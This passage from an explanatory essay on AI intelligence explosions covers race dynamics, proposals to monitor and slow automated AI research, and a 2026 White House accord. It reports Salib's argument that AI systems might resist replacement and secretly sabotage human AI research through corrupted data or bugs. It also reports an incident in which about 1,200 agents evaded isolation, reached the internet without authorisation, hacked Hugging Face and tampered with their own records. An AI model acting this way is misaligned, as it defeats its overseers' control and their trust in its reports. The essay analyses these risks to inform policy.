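| **Country stops** | 4 | 0 |
| **Country races** | 3 | 2 |

With these values, stopping is the better choice only if the country is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will stop too. Inspections that raised its confidence from one-half to nine-tenths would change its decision without changing either country's preferences. The West Point argument is therefore strong against one country stopping alone, but weaker against an agreement that both sides can check. Salib doubts that countries would keep their promises without enforcement.

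Chan and colleagues warn that a country might also threaten or attack a rival that seemed close to an explosion, in order to prevent it. They want governments to decide in advance whether and how to deter others from scaling up automated research. Such a threat could slow the race, but it could also start the kind of war that Chalmers counted as a situational defeater.

### Proposals to monitor and slow automated research

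Some of the people asking for more government control have senior jobs at the companies concerned. *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports that Chan's co-authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a co-founder of Anthropic. They want governments to find out how far companies have automated AI research, develop ways to constrain it, and prepare for the effects of an explosion, but they do not call for an immediate halt. Governments would have to take these steps in advance, because an explosion would move faster than normal policymaking.

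Companies use their newest systems internally first, so a company could automate much of its research without outsiders knowing. According to Chan and colleagues, existing reporting rules either don't cover this use adequately or don't specify what companies must report. They suggest standard reports on how much of the research AI does, how fast algorithms are improving, how companies oversee their AI researchers, and what has gone wrong. Independent evaluators could also test systems before companies use them internally, or work inside the companies, as resident inspectors do at American nuclear plants.

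Governments could constrain the research by making further development conditional on safety measures, or by limiting how much capabilities may increase in a given period. They could also prepare to pause particular research workloads in data centres, because restricting the sale of new chips would not stop a software intelligence explosion.

The third request, preparation, is mainly about coping with an explosion. It includes emergency plans, medical defences against AI-assisted biological attacks, and safeguards on governments' own use of AI. Chan and colleagues accept that slowing AI research would also delay its benefits, and that a government could abuse its powers by slowing every company except one it favours.

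Ord lists similar restrictions, including monthly speed limits, enforced pauses at set levels of capability, and bans on some approaches to self-improvement. He also suggests that companies report their generation times, which would let regulators judge whether their rules were keeping up. If a company completed a generation every month and doubled its algorithmic efficiency each time, a regulator receiving quarterly reports would see an eightfold jump between reports.

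Generation times also affect what a rule can achieve. If companies had to wait three months before using each new system for research, Ord's theorem implies that growth could never reach infinity. But if each system were ten times as efficient as the last, efficiency would still rise 10,000-fold in a year. Adding a limit of one doubling per generation would reduce the rise to sixteenfold, but four doublings a year is still about two and a half times the recent pace. Regulators would also need an agreed measure of progress, and Ord warns that present measurements are rough and noisy.

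### The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Their commitments are voluntary and cover internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the companies agreed to four layers of oversight, with both internal and external audits, and that the White House was considering making the framework binding.

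If the audits cover automated research and their results reach governments, they could provide some of the information that Chan and colleagues want. Earlier voluntary reviews left outsiders with little to check. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined Anthropic's February risk report, the company answered more than two dozen questions, but its report still relied heavily on non-public evidence.

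Audits and board oversight also do not by themselves limit how fast a company may automate its research. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves", which is close to what the West Point group expected. By contrast, Hiscott and Hendrycks describe the launch of Team Human, a public campaign for an international agreement to slow AI development.

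### Why a machine might refuse

Even if people carry on, the machines might not. Chalmers thought that AI+ systems might be unwilling to create successors, either because people had designed them that way or because they realised that successors were not in their interests. The machine in Good's science-fiction story refused for the second reason, because it didn't want to lose its job.

Salib develops this remark into a full argument. People worry that a highly capable AI may have goals that conflict with theirs, and that it may gather resources and resist being switched off, because both help with almost any goal. An AI that builds a more capable AI takes the same risk unless it can solve *alignment*, which means giving the new system goals that match its builder's. Salib adds that talk of an AI's fears and goals can be metaphorical, as long as the system acts as if it had them.

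Copying its goal into a successor may not be enough for an AI to align the successor with itself. Salib imagines an AI that values only the paper clips it makes itself. If it gives its successor a copy of that goal, the successor will value only its own paper clips, and the two will compete for resources.

Training the successor to maximise the same total may also fail, because training doesn't reliably produce the goal that the trainers reward. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a virtual world where keys were scarce. When they moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. It had apparently learned to value keys for their own sake. An AI that acquired its goals through training like this might not be able to find them among its billions of parameters, let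 alone pass them on.

Salib argues that whether AI systems would decline to improve themselves depends on the order in which they acquire three abilities: improving AI, understanding the danger of doing so, and aligning a successor. He expects understanding the danger to come first, because most people can do it, and alignment to come last, because nobody has managed it. A system at about human level could then improve itself but would choose to wait. Salib predicts that progress will level off at that point, "at least if the AIs have any say".

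### Why it might continue anyway

The usual view is that AIs able to improve themselves probably will. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book Yudkowsky co-wrote, argues this on the grounds that being smarter helps with almost any goal. Salib accepts the benefit but thinks the risk usually outweighs it. Whether it does depends on the type of improvement. A system could get faster chips, better tools or temporary copies of itself without training a new mind. Salib replies that a large increase in speed might change a system's priorities, and that copies might become rivals. Even so, these steps look safer than building a successor from scratch, and they are enough for a speed explosion or a population explosion.

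A system might also solve alignment, and Salib agrees that it could then go ahead safely. It might go ahead without a complete solution if waiting were also dangerous. Chalmers gives the example of a crisis in which saving the world requires a powerful successor immediately, leaving no time to get its values right.

Other systems may have no such preferences. Salib concedes that people could use narrow AI systems, with no awareness of having goals, to improve AI. He does not count this as self-improvement, but it could still drive an intelligence explosion. Developers also want models that are good at AI research, so they have a reason to retrain any that refuse to do it. Chalmers suggested instead designing early systems to dislike creating successors, so that people could study each generation before allowing the next. He called this "very far from foolproof", and companies trying to automate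 their research have an incentive to avoid it.

The most important reply for now is that people, not AI systems, decide whether to train the next model. When Salib first posted the paper in May 2023, the leading model, GPT-4, could explain why one AI should fear a more capable one, but it was not very good at AI research. Today's systems do much more of that research. The first two abilities therefore seem to be arriving in the order he predicted, and progress has not levelled off. This shows that a system's ability to describe the danger will not stop the process, though it doesn't refute his prediction about what would happen if the AIs could choose.

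Having no say in whether it is replaced could also give a reluctant system a reason to help. Suppose people will replace it whatever it does, the replacement has a 10 per cent chance of sharing its goals, and taking part could raise this to 40 per cent. The system would do better to take part, for much the same reason the West Point group thought the United States would. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of their successors. Doing so would change where the process led without ending it.

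Salib suggests that AI systems might instead work together to stop people from building better ones, for example by corrupting data or adding bugs. He thinks they might cooperate more easily than people, because there would be few of them at first, they might be able to show each other their code, and identical copies could predict each other's choices.

There is now some evidence that AI agents can coordinate without permission. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents set up a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own records. But the incident is not evidence that the agents cared about being replaced, and sabotaging a company's research for years would be much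 harder to hide.

### Whether one willing builder is enough

Someone might reply to all these doubts that only one AI+ has to strongly want a more capable successor for the process to continue. Chalmers thought this might be right if that system were the first AI+, but that if others already existed, they might be able to control it.

The same applies to companies and countries. If ten builders decide independently and each has a 90 per cent chance of declining, the chance that all ten decline is 35 per cent. Copies of a single model would not decide independently, so they would be more likely to all make the same choice.

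A willing builder also needs resources. In the Jones model with λ at 0.6, a project with a hundredth of the leader's research effort progresses at about a sixteenth of the leader's pace. It might still set off an explosion eventually, but the others would have time to notice and intervene. They might have no time if the builder were already ahead and controlled much of the world's compute. The decisions of the leading companies, and of the governments able to control large data centres, therefore matter much more than whether everyone agrees.

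### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

The AI Futures Project's forecasts for 2027 assume no substantial slowdown, so they are not overall probabilities. If there were a 60 per cent chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 without intervention, and people would prevent it in 30 per cent of those cases, the overall probability would be 42 per cent.

The 30 per cent applies only to futures in which progress is fast enough for such a researcher to arrive. Governments are probably more likely to intervene in those futures than in slower ones, so adjusting the figure by the general chance of a slowdown would adjust it too little. Leaving out a slowdown is still reasonable when advising governments, because they need to know what would happen if they did nothing.
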